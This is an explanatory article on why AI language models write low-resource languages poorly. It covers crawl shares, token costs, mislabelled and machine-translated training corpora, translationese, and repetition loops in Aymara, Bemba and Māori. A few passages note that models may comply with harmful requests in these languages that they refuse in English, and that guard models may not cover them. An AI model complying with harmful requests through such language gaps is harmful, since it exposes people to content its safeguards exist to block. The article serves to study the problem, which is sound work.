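# Degenerate text and weaker safety behaviour of AI language models in low-resource languages

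## Low-resource languages and how language models are trained on them

AI language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from large collections of text. A few dozen languages supply plenty of this text, but most of the world's 7,000 or so languages supply very little, and models tend to write those languages badly. Research describes three main failures. A model may repeat a word or phrase until something cuts the output off. It may write fluent text with invented facts, or even invented words. And it may help with a harmful request that it would refuse in English. How often each happens varies widely between languages and models, and for refusals, results from 2023 differ greatly from those of 2026.

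### What counts as low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train on. Researchers often measure this by a language's share of Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages and a major source of training text. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) uses a common cut-off of less than 0.1% of the archive. By its figures, Kiswahili (Swahili) and Afrikaans each make up 0.0095%, isiZulu 0.0011% and isiXhosa 0.0007%. The May 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages (Common Crawl, 2026), so isiXhosa's share is about 15,000 pages.

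The share is a rough measure. Common Crawl assigns each page a main language with an automatic detector that recognises only 160 languages, so most languages have no figure. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models in thirty languages, notes that the detector probably also undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. Common Crawl acknowledges that the archive itself is skewed towards English.

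Another approach sorts languages into tiers. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, defined six classes by the number of Wikipedia pages, as a stand-in for raw text, and the number of labelled datasets, in which people have annotated examples for some task. Class 5 holds seven languages, among them English, Spanish and Japanese. Class 0, with virtually no text, holds 2,191 languages, 88% of the total, spoken by about a billion people. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for replacing the Wikipedia count with Common Crawl size, since newer models learn from the wider web. Burkert and colleagues combine a language's share of Common Crawl with ratings of its institutional and digital support.

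None of these measures tracks the number of speakers. The speaker counts and shares below come from Burkert and colleagues. The page counts are order-of-magnitude estimates, calculated by applying those shares to the May 2026 crawl.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl | Approximate pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% | 890 million |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 820,000 |
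| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 220,000 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | 65,000 |
| Quechua (Cusco-Collao) | under 1 | 0.001% | 22,000 |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001% | 2,200 |

Tagalog has over 200 times as many speakers as Icelandic but only about a quarter as much text. Burkert and colleagues suggest this is because the Philippine internet is largely in English. The same will be true wherever people speak one language at home and use another for school, government and the web.

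Yoruba, Quechua and Māori are short of text in different ways. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers, mostly in Nigeria and Benin, but *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents a translation system for 1,600 languages, lists it as low-resource. Models still handle it moderately well. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) collects scores for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on three tests of knowledge, inference and arithmetic. The model averaged 63.6% in Yoruba, compared with 74.4% in Swahili and 37.0% in Wolof.

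*Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (2025) reports that Peru's 2017 census counted about 3.8 million Quechua speakers. But Quechua is a language family with more than 40 varieties, and text in one is only partly useful for another. Burkert and colleagues place the Cusco-Collao variety in their lowest tier of support.

Māori has roughly 200,000 speakers in New Zealand and a small web presence, a disproportionate share of which comes from a few institutions. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced 6.8% of the Māori pages in FineWeb-2, a public corpus of web text for training models, to state media, in this case public broadcasters. The figure for Chinese is 0.2%. There is less evidence on how well current models write Māori than there is for the other two languages. M-GATE, for example, tests Fijian and Quechua but not Māori or Yoruba.

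Across the languages M-GATE covers, translation quality correlates strongly (0.86) with the logarithm of crawl share, and the penalty for low-resource languages has shrunk with successive model releases. However, a model can translate a language well without fully commanding it. Burkert and colleagues also had models judge whether sentences were grammatical, and the best scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linguists had picked those sentences because they fooled other models, so the score applies to hard cases rather than everyday writing.

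### From web text to an answer

A program called a tokeniser splits text into the units a language model works on, called tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a single byte. Most tokenisers are built using byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts from single bytes or characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text, joins them into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size, typically 100,000 to 260,000 tokens in recent models. As a result, common English words become single tokens, while words from a language that hardly appears in the sample remain split into several.

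The model is trained on next-token prediction, which means computing, from the tokens so far, the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to lower the penalty.

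Pretraining, the first and longest phase, repeats this over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. This text is unevenly divided between languages. *FineWeb2* (2025), which documents the corpus that holds those Māori pages, reports 589 billion words of Russian alone. Quality control also differs between languages. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose developers kept only the best tenth or third of the FineWeb-2 documents in 20 high-resource languages and sampled all other languages at random. Keeping a tenth of the 605 million Russian documents leaves about 60 million, but for a language with a few thousand documents it would leave only a few hundred. The data for small languages therefore stays noisy, with some pages labelled as the wrong language and others consisting of raw machine translation.

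A pretrained model continues text and does not consistently refuse any kind of request. Safety training teaches it to refuse. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of suitable refusals. They also collect judgements of which of two responses is better, then adjust the model to make the preferred kind more probable. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, attributes the English bias of these methods to their need for annotated data and human feedback, which barely exist in most languages. It cites a case in Hausa where a model recommended toxic local products as safe for people.

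Companies have disclosed little work on the problem. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at 24 leading models with published reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, and five reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language. Some companies may have done such work without reporting it, and the count predates the current generation of models.

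When someone asks the trained model a question, a program draws one token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours probable tokens. If one token is four times as probable as another at temperature 1, the program picks it four times as often at that setting, sixteen times as often at 0.5 and twice as often at 2. At 0 it always picks the most probable token. Because each drawn token becomes part of the input, an early error can lead to later ones.

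Many services also use a guard model, a separate classifier that scores requests or responses for harm and blocks those above a threshold. The guard model is trained on its own data, so it may not cover the same languages as the model it screens.

### How a skill carries over from English

GPT-4o solved 64.8% of the Yoruba arithmetic problems in the scores that Somide collected, although few web pages can have taught it arithmetic in Yoruba. Researchers call this use of skills learned in other languages cross-lingual transfer. A model has one set of parameters for all its languages. If a Yoruba sentence and its English translation produce similar activations (the numbers the model computes between input and output), whatever the model learned to do with the English sentence will largely work for the Yoruba one. Pretraining favours such sharing because one general solution lowers the penalty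 in several languages at once, and because names, numerals, loanwords and translated pages link the languages. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) examines the stronger hypothesis that models process other languages through something close to English.

A model needs enough text in two languages to line them up and share what it learns between them. Sharing also seems to depend on how similar the languages are. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that transfer works better between languages with similar structures, and they found that 549 of 1,139 categories in a database of grammatical features occur only in their three lowest-resource classes of languages. They also cite a 2019 system for matching sentences with their translations, which failed for 60.7% of sentences from English to Amharic and 7.8% from English to Arabic. Both are Semitic languages, and Joshi and colleagues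 attribute the gap to Amharic's rarer grammatical features. However, Arabic also has far more text, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of grammar from the effect of the amount of text.

Afrikaans and Kiswahili make a better comparison because their crawl shares are equal. Marx and Dunaiski used Google Translate to translate English prompts into each language and back, then measured how much of the original wording survived. On BLEU, which scores overlapping word sequences from 0 to 1, Afrikaans reached 0.67 and Kiswahili 0.52. Afrikaans probably scored higher because it descends from Dutch, so a translation system can draw on what it has learned from Dutch and its relatives, whereas Kiswahili has no close relative with that much training text.

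A refusal learned in English will carry over to isiZulu only if the isiZulu request triggers the same internal signal of harm. Researchers have partly located this signal as a "refusal direction" in the model's activations. The model may process the request well enough to answer it but still not detect that it is harmful. In a language it handles less well, its answer may not even be relevant.

### More tokens for the same content

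The usual measure of how finely a tokeniser splits a language is fertility, which *The Token Tax* (2025) defines as the number of tokens divided by the number of words. In that paper, Somide computed it on professional translations of the same sentences into 19 African languages. With the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-5, English averages 1.22 tokens per word and Yoruba 2.26, or about 24 and 45 tokens for a 20-word sentence. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports that sentences of roughly 20 words with matching content take about 26 tokens in English and 45 to 48 in Serbian Cyrillic. Serbian has far more text available than Yoruba, and its high count is partly due to script, since the same Serbian sentences in Latin letters need noticeably fewer tokens.

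Somide converts these ratios into costs. Providers charge by the token, so Yoruba, which needs 1.85 times as many tokens per word as English, costs 1.85 times as much, and an answer takes 1.85 times as long to generate. He estimates that a service with a million queries a month would pay about $183,000 a year in English and $339,000 in Yoruba. This assumes that a Yoruba translation has as many words as its English original, which may not be true. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, avoids the assumption by counting every token in whole translated news texts. On six current tokenisers, the median of 124 translations needed 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as the English, depending on the tokeniser. Tahitian, a close relative of Māori, needed 2.08 to 2.36 times as many, partly because writers often type its glottal stop as an apostrophe, which breaks words apart.

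Languages that need more tokens also fit less text in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. By Somide's figures, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 words of English and 57,000 of Yoruba. Long conversations therefore reach the limit sooner. Serval simulated a session in which each turn adds content that would take 5,000 tokens in English. The window fills at turn 26 in English and at turn 19 in French. The same calculation with Serval's Tahitian ratio for that tokeniser, 2.22, gives turn 12. Once the window is full, the program has to drop or compress earlier parts of the conversation.

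*The Token Tax* estimates that doubling the number of tokens also quadruples the cost of training, because the computation needed for attention, the operation that relates every token to the others, grows with the square of the number of tokens. As Serval notes, this is closer to an upper limit than a prediction, since attention is only one part of the computation.

Better vocabularies can remove much of the penalty. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) found that languages with their own scripts, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many tokens as Latin-script languages with ChatGPT's tokeniser. Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, compared tokenisers within single languages, which avoids distortion from scripts that use different numbers of bytes per character. Google's Gemma 3 packs 5.5 times as much Hindi into a token as GPT-2 did in 2019, while English gained less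 than 10%. The gain depends on more than vocabulary size. In Somide's data, Amharic falls from 9.7 times the English rate with GPT-4's tokeniser to 2.5 times with Gemma 4's, which has about 262,000 tokens. N'Ko, a West African script, remains at 8.7 times the English rate with Gemma 4 but falls to 6.0 with Qwen 3, which has a much smaller vocabulary.

Researchers disagree about whether the extra tokens also make models less accurate. According to Serval's summary, *The Token Tax* found that higher fertility predicts lower accuracy across 16 African languages. Somide found no such link for GPT-4o across 15 (a correlation of 0.04), though a sample that small could easily miss a real effect. He attributes most of the variation in accuracy to the amount of training text. Wolof fits that explanation. It has the lowest accuracy of the 15, although it needs only 1.5 times as many tokens per word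 as English, fewer than Yoruba.

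## Machine-translated and mislabelled text in training data

A language can appear to have much more training text than it does. A corpus may label thousands of documents as being in a small language when its speakers wrote only a few of them. Much of the rest may be mislabelled pages and machine translation.

### From web page to corpus

Builders of training corpora usually start with pages from Common Crawl. *FineWeb2* describes each step in building the FineWeb-2 corpus from 96 crawls dating from 2013 to April 2024. A program first drops pages from known adult sites and extracts the readable text from the HTML. A classifier then assigns each page a language. Next, the program finds groups of near-identical pages and keeps one page from each. Finally, it removes pages that break certain rules, such as those that are highly repetitive or contain fewer than two of the language's most common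 words. The resulting corpus has 5 billion documents in 1,868 combinations of language and script. About a third of these combinations have 100 documents or fewer.

Language identification is the step most likely to go wrong for small languages. Dataset builders have to classify billions of pages, so they choose small, fast programs that look at short sequences of letters, such as "th" and "ing" in English. FineWeb-2 uses GlotLID, which covers 1,880 languages. It gives each page a language and a confidence score, and the pipeline discards pages that score below a threshold for that language. In Swahili, a threshold of 0.3 discarded 64% of the pages. A small model trained on the remainder averaged 10.9% on a set of tests where guessing scores 0, while one trained on all the pages averaged 8.8%. The developers compared thresholds in nine languages, of which they class only Swahili and Telugu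 as low-resource, and extrapolated the settings for most languages outside those nine.

### Why a good classifier collects the wrong pages

Language classifiers often score above 90% in tests. *Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) showed that this is not enough for web text, because the tests contain similar amounts of text in every language, while the web has far more in some languages than in others.

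If one page in 100,000 is in the target language, roughly the share of Cusco-Collao Quechua in Common Crawl, then a crawl of 100 million pages contains 1,000 pages in that language. A classifier that finds 95% of those pages and wrongly accepts 0.1% of all others will accept 950 correct pages and about 100,000 incorrect ones. Only 0.94% of the accepted pages are in the target language.

In general, if x is the language's share of the web, r the fraction of its pages that the classifier finds, and f the fraction of other pages that it wrongly accepts, then:

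genuine share of accepted pages = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

When x is tiny, the share of accepted pages that are genuine depends almost entirely on f. In the example, even if the classifier found every genuine page, that share would rise to only 0.99%. For half of the accepted pages to be genuine, f would have to fall about a hundredfold, to one error in 105,000 pages.

Caswell and colleagues found this problem when they crawled about 100 billion documents with a classifier for 224 languages. The classifier had performed well in tests, but for many of the smaller languages only around 5% of the text it collected was in the right language. The errors followed patterns. Half of the supposed Oromo text, for instance, was English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because the letter sequences in "essay" are very common in Oromo. Much of the "Uyghur" was Kazakh and Kyrgyz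 in Arabic script, which the classifier had been trained to recognise only in Cyrillic. Caswell and colleagues add that published figures for each language's share of the web probably come from similar classifiers, so the Quechua share above is also uncertain.

Later filters can fail for related reasons. *FineWeb2* reports that its pipeline collected 2 terabytes of text labelled as Dagbani, a language with about a million speakers. This was a tenth of the size of the finished corpus for all languages, and most of the text was in English and German. The check for common words should have caught this, but the developers had taken their list of common Dagbani words from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors had copied in English articles to translate later. The list included English words as a result. After the developers cleaned the list, the check removed over 99% of the text.

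### An audit of 205 corpora

In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) measured how common such errors were in five public text collections, including mC4, which Google used to train its multilingual model mT5. For each of 205 language-specific corpora in these collections, a volunteer read about 100 random lines and marked each as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all. Three of the collections pair sentences with translations, and there the volunteers also marked incorrect translations. Where the team could not find a speaker, volunteers used dictionaries and web searches. In one collection, the non-speakers' labels agreed with those of proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was correct.

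Fifteen corpora had no correct lines in the sample, and 87 were less than half correct. Much of the Hawaiian in mC4 was Twi, a language of Ghana, and much of the Shona was Kinyarwanda. In WikiMatrix, which pairs sentences from different Wikipedia editions, about two-thirds of the pairs in an average language were not translations of each other. One pair matched an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK with a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. Kreutzer and colleagues warn that such pairs could make a translation system more likely to output invented facts.

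The problems had gone largely unreported because most of the text in these collections is in high-resource languages, where quality is good. The table shows the share of correct lines with all languages weighted equally and with each weighted by its amount of text.

| Collection | Every language equal | Weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl | 76% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | 24% | 51% |
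| OSCAR | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | 72% | 93% |

The auditors deliberately chose many of the smallest corpora, so these figures do not describe all the languages in each collection. For the languages they checked, the figures may overstate the text's quality, because the volunteers were told to overlook minor mistakes.

Kreutzer and colleagues filtered the worst parts of CCAligned with a stronger classifier. This raised the share of correct Lingala from 8% to 80% but also discarded half of the correct Lingala sentences, a serious loss for a language with so little text. For 21 languages, they also compared the audit results with the scores of a translation model trained partly on these collections. The scores correlated with the size of a language's corpus (0.66), less strongly with the share of correct lines (0.44), and most strongly with the product of the two (0.73), which estimates the number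 of correct sentences. With so few languages, the gap between 0.66 and 0.73 could be due to chance.

### Text translated into many languages at once

The audit did not estimate how much of the text was machine-translated. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) estimated this indirectly in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*. They took sentence pairs that software had matched as translations in web crawls from December 2017 to February 2020, and merged pairs that shared a sentence. If "hello" appears in one pair with the Spanish "hola" and in another with the Portuguese "olá", all three go into one group. This produced 2.2 billion groups containing 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

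The number of languages a sentence appears in is a clue to how it was translated. A website that hires translators pays for every language it adds, so it usually stops at a few. A translation plug-in can add dozens at almost no cost. A sentence that appears in eight or more languages has therefore probably been machine-translated, though there are exceptions, such as scripture.

If this is right, sentences that appear in many languages should also be worse translations. Thompson and colleagues used an automatic quality measure to score a million sentence pairs in each of eight language directions. Sentences that appeared in only two languages averaged 74.5, and those in eight or more averaged 68.3. In all eight directions, scores fell with each increase in the number of languages. However, every direction was between large languages such as English, German and Chinese, so the test does not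 directly cover low-resource ones.

The study's best-known figure is that 57.1% of translated sentences belong to groups of three or more languages. The figure does not describe the whole web, for which the team had totals in only the 54 largest languages. In English, 9.4% of all sentences had at least one translation, compared with 17.5% in French. The claim that machine translation makes up a large part of the web in small languages rests on the average group size, which rises from 4.0 in the ten largest languages to 8.6 in the ten smallest. The claim also has some informal support from the builders of ParaCrawl, one of the collections in the 2021 audit. They told the team that simple rules against common translation plug-ins removed most of their paired text in small languages that popular translation systems cover.

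Languages without a translation system in 2020 would have avoided the problem. Systems such as Omnilingual MT now cover 1,600 languages, so many of those previously unaffected may be affected in future crawls.

The quality of the source text matters too. English sentences in the collection averaged 104 characters when they were translated into just one other language, and 60 when they appeared in eight or more languages. Linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic, and the share on conversation and opinion rose from 22.5% among sentences in the fewest languages to 40.1% among those in the most. When the team searched the web for 100 of the conversation and opinion sentences, most came from low-effort articles, such as six tips for new boat owners. Thompson and colleagues suspect that publishers write such articles in English and translate them in bulk to earn advertising money.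 A model may then learn a small language largely from these articles, which would be a poor basis even if the translations were perfect.

### What newer corpora do about it

Recent corpora try harder to catch mislabelled pages. FineWeb-2 has a list of telltale words for each language. A word qualifies if more than 85% of its occurrences, across reference texts in all the languages, are in that one language. Where the lists suggest heavy contamination, the pipeline drops pages that contain none of the words, unless the web address suggests that the page is in the language.

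To test this, the developers asked native speakers of three languages to check 2,000 random documents. *FineWeb2* reports that filtering raised the genuine share of the Bavarian text from 69% to 95%. For Gilaki, a language of northern Iran, the share rose from 2% to 27%, and for Moroccan Arabic from 1.8% to 4.1%. Most of the "Gilaki" documents were therefore still in another language. Gilaki was among the worst cases, though. For about two-thirds of the 1,900 languages with word lists, the lists flagged no more than 10% of the documents.

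*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) presents a corpus of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. Fluent speakers of 23 of them read random samples, averaging about 350 documents per language. The team estimates that 4% to 11% of the Yoruba documents are in the wrong language. The estimate is 19% to 31% for Asturian, which the classifier confuses with Spanish, and 66% to 75% for Bosnian, most of which is Serbian. Bosnian and Serbian are so similar that this error probably harms a model much less than English labelled as Dagbani would. Yoruba is the only African language in the check, which therefore provides little evidence about the others.

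Correctly labelled text can still come from a narrow range of sources. In FineWeb-2, 1,320 of the 1,868 sets take more than half of their documents from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. This is partly because little other text in these languages exists online. The classifiers also learned many of these languages from Bible translations, so they recognise religious text better than, for example, posts on a football forum. Some small Wikipedia editions contain a lot of machine translation.

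Neither corpus gives a good estimate of how much machine translation it contains. *FineWeb2* describes no filter for machine translation. The readers who checked HPLT 3.0 marked documents as unnatural if they were "very obvious machine translation", but also if they consisted of search keywords or boilerplate. They marked 0% to 5% of the Yoruba documents as unnatural. Such judgements vary a lot between people, and one Czech reader marked 34% of documents as unnatural while another marked 1%. The check would also miss fluent machine translation.

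*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used language classifiers on real web text in 109 languages, which more than eighty annotators had labelled line by line. The results show that older tests, which mostly use clean text, overstate accuracy on web pages for many languages. None of the eight classifiers did well on every kind of text. The new test may still be too easy, because Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had to use existing classifiers to find their sample, which therefore leaves out pages that all of those classifiers miss.

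### Translationese

Even a correct translation often differs from what a native speaker would write. Translationese is text that keeps the wording and grammar of its source language. Text translated from English may contain no outright mistakes but follow English sentence patterns and avoid expressions that have no English counterpart.

*Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development* reports on language model experiments at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, in which the team used Google Translate to turn English instructions into Māori. One result begins "Ka hoatu he ahanoa whakauru, hangaia he algorithm", which seems to come from a programming exercise that opens with "Given an input object, create an algorithm". The English "given" sets up a condition, but the Māori states that an input object is given, then tells the reader to build an algorithm. It also keeps the order of the English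 clauses and leaves the word "algorithm" in English.

The report compares this with a greeting from a collection of authentic Māori texts, which offers good wishes to the fish that lies here and to the canoe from which it was caught. The fish is the North Island and the canoe is the South Island, because in Māori tradition Māui pulled up the North Island while fishing from his canoe. Nobody translating English instructions would write such a line, so a model trained only on translations would be unlikely to learn this way of writing.

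The Waikato team also trained a small classifier to tell machine-translated text from authentic text, and it was right about 98% of the time. That accuracy may overstate how distinctive translationese is. The translated texts were instructions and answers, while the authentic ones covered other subjects, so the classifier could have relied partly on topic. It also tended to label short sentences as machine-translated whatever their origin.

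### Whether translated text helps or harms a model

Thompson and colleagues warn that training on machine translation could make models less fluent and more likely to make things up, but they did not test this. Without machine-translated text, the smallest languages may have almost no training text, or only the Bible, so the useful comparison is between a model trained with machine-translated text and the same model trained without it.

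Dhawan, Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing*, made this comparison for systems that translate from Spanish into three South American languages. They trained one version on existing sentence pairs and another on the same pairs plus machine-made ones. For Aymara and Guarani, they made the extra pairs by machine-translating Spanish image captions. The scores below use chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

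| Language | Existing pairs | Score without added pairs | Score with added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aymara | 6,531 | 26.85 | 30.82 |
| Guarani | 26,032 | 42.00 | 44.00 |
| Quechua | 154,008 | 37.12 | 37.83 |

The gain was largest where there was least existing text. But Aymara also received 29,000 added pairs and Quechua fewer than 10,000, so the difference may partly reflect how much the team added. The results also come from translation, where the system has a source sentence to follow, while a chatbot has to compose its own sentences. A score based on overlap with a reference would not measure whether those sentences sound natural.

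Some corpus builders now add machine translation on purpose. Oepen and colleagues translated 28 billion tokens of educational English web text into 36 European languages and variants, including Irish and Maltese, producing about a trillion tokens. They then did the same with a larger English collection. Small models trained on the translations gave encouraging results on standard tests, but the team calls for more thorough studies that also measure the quality of the language. Oepen's team chose good source documents and a known translation system, and labelled the output as synthetic, unlike the translated text that Thompson and colleagues found on the web. Evidence that the team's text helps models would therefore not show that bulk-translated advertising pages help them too.

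The Waikato experiments show what can go wrong in a chat model. The team wanted a model that would answer questions in Māori, but they had no good set of Māori instructions and answers to train it on. They machine-translated about 30% of Alpaca, an English set, along with short Wikipedia passages on Māori gods and tribes. They added translation exercises and artificial question-and-answer pairs, each made from two consecutive sentences in a thesis written in Māori, then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on the mixture.

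Before this, Llama 2 understood some Māori but always replied in English. Afterwards it sometimes replied in Māori, with serious errors. When asked about the benefits of school, it began a sensible sentence and then repeated the word "momo" ("type") over and over. When asked about the Treaty of Waitangi, which the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed in 1840, it gave the right year but named the governments of India and Asia as the parties.

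*Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development* includes no version of the model trained without the translated instructions, so their effect is unclear. A native speaker had told the team that Google's Māori was poor, but the artificial pairs may have done as much harm, since the second sentence of a pair does not answer the first. Llama 2 had also learned little Māori before the team fine-tuned it. Later, the team gave up on fine-tuning and supplied several unmodified models with Māori documents to answer from. A small version of Llama 3 also fell into a repetition loop, although nobody at Waikato had trained it on translated text. NeMo, a somewhat larger model from Mistral and Nvidia, gave reasonable answers to a similar set of questions, which suggests that the choice of starting model mattered a great deal. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are far more capable.

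The shortage that led the team to Google Translate also affects safety training, where developers often translate English examples of harmful requests and refusals.

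## Repetition loops and output in the wrong language

The Waikato model that answered a question about school with a long run of "momo" had fallen into a repetition loop. Models also loop in English, so a shortage of training text cannot be the only cause.

### How a loop forms

Language models are trained on text that contains many repeated phrases, such as song refrains, page menus and legal boilerplate, so they learn that a phrase that has already appeared is likely to appear again. If a model writes a phrase twice by chance, both copies become part of its input and make a third more likely, which in turn makes a fourth more likely.

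*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that repeating the sentence "Answer is A" in a model's input raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that repetition usually raises a sentence's probability more if the sentence was probable to begin with. A model running at temperature 0 tends to write probable sentences.

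Chen and Wang (2026) explain in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that the chance of a loop repeating for another full cycle is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token in a ten-token phrase has a probability of 0.95, that chance is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. At 0.999 per token, it is 99%.

| Probability of each token | One more cycle | Ten more cycles | Average number of further cycles |
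|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 9.5 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 99 |

The table assumes that the probabilities stay constant. In practice they tend to rise with each cycle, so a real loop would usually last longer.

A common setting called top-p can make a loop impossible to escape. It ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the top ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9, and discards the rest. If the loop's next token has a probability of 0.95, it reaches the threshold alone and becomes the only candidate. The phrase that had a 60% chance of another cycle is now certain to repeat. Chen and Wang call this a lock. They gave eleven small open models sentences and other short passages repeated up to 200 times. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages stayed locked through the last ten repetitions, depending on the model,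 compared with none without top-p.

Turning top-p off helped much less when the models wrote freely. When asked for structured text such as tables and lists, Qwen3-4B looped until it reached the length limit in 59 of 360 outputs with its recommended settings, and in 53 at the same temperature without top-p. Even if the model can sample a token that would end the loop, that token may be so improbable that it does not appear within a few thousand tokens.

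Loop rates in English depend heavily on the model and the task. For *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) generated 256,000 texts with sixteen open models from short openings such as "Actually,". Repeated phrases appeared in 1.9% of the texts from DeepSeek models and 10.3% of those from Qwen models. Over 96% of these loops ran to the length limit. The test left out the formatting that chat services normally add, so its rates may not apply to ordinary conversations.

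Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* that Google's Gemma 4 models are particularly prone to repetition loops when writing long factual lists. The smallest model looped in seven of eight attempts to list the 88 constellations. In one attempt it got most of the first 47 right, then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41.

### Repetitive data or copying circuits

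One explanation for loops is that the training text causes them. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, describes the main evidence, a 2023 experiment by Li and colleagues. They sorted text by how repetitive it was and trained copies of GPT-2 on the different portions. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output. Li and colleagues also interfered with the models' attention to repeated words during training, which showed that the link was causal.

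The other explanation is that loops come from copying circuits inside the trained network. The best-known are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. To reduce looping, Lazaridis and colleagues altered small sets of components in four Gemma 4 models, in one case only two neurons. On prompts and random seeds that they had not used to choose the components, loops fell from 46 to 12 of 384 outputs. However, the components that seemed most responsible differed from one output to the next, so they do not claim to have found a general loop circuit.

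Both explanations could be right, since the training text shapes the circuits. Vera Zúñiga tried to separate them by comparing 17 existing models. He started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens, repeatedly took the most probable next token given only the last two, and recorded how often the model ended up repeating a single token forever. Pythia-160m did so from 43% of the starts, while GPT-Neo-125m, which is similar in size and was trained on the same collection of text, did so from 5%. On this measure, the training text alone does not determine whether a model gets stuck.

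However, the measure is far removed from ordinary writing. When he let the models see the last 16 tokens, the effect disappeared in four of the six he tested. He also stresses that comparing finished models cannot refute an experiment that changed the training data. The evidence that repetitive data causes loops is therefore still stronger, although it does not rule out that differences between networks also contribute.

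Imperfect learning is another cause of looping. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to models that write out long chains of reasoning. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. Most models also looped more on harder problems.

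To illustrate their explanation, suppose that at some point 70% of the training examples continue with the correct next step and 30% restate something already said. A model that cannot distinguish the correct step from four other possible steps divides the 70% evenly among the five, giving each 14%. Restating still has 30%, so it becomes the most probable continuation, and at temperature 0 the model always chooses it.

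The same thing could happen in a language with little training text. A model trained on little Aymara may be unable to predict which of several words fits next, whereas repeating the last word requires almost no knowledge of the language. Corpora in small languages may also be unusually repetitive, because much of their text comes from bulk translation and a few religious sites. Both explanations are inferences, since none of these experiments varied the amount or quality of text in a low-resource language and then counted loops.

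### Degenerate text in Aymara and Bemba

One study provides direct evidence that leading models have looped often in two low-resource languages. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write short texts for translation tests. Each model wrote 200 texts per language direction at temperature 0, following instructions that varied the topic, length and style. The analysis focused on texts in Aymara, a language of the Andes, and Bemba, a language of Zambia. The team counted a text as degenerate if it contained at least ten repeating 4-grams (sequences of four consecutive words).

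By this measure, 22.3% of Gemini's texts (89 of 400) were degenerate, compared with 5.8% of GPT-4.1's (23 of 400) and none of Claude's. Percentages from a later test in the paper imply that Gemini's rate was 26% in Aymara and 18.5% in Bemba. One of the Aymara texts begins with ordinary sentences about mobile phones, but after the phrase "yaqha lurawinak" ("other activities") it repeats "lurawinak" dozens of times.

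All three models wrote varied texts in English, but in Aymara and Bemba they used a narrower vocabulary than human writers. This was true even of Claude, which never looped. The narrower vocabulary fits the idea that models fall back on a few familiar patterns in languages they have learned poorly. But Claude's result shows that a model can write in these languages without looping. The companies do not publish enough about their training data to show whether Claude was trained on more Aymara and Bemba text than the other models or learned more from the same amount. The looping rates may be higher than in everyday use, because temperature 0 encourages loops.

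Newer models have replaced all three, and none of the loop studies above repeats the count with them. The studies also give no rate for Māori, Yoruba or Quechua. The Waikato examples show that loops happen in Māori but not how often, and they come from much weaker models.

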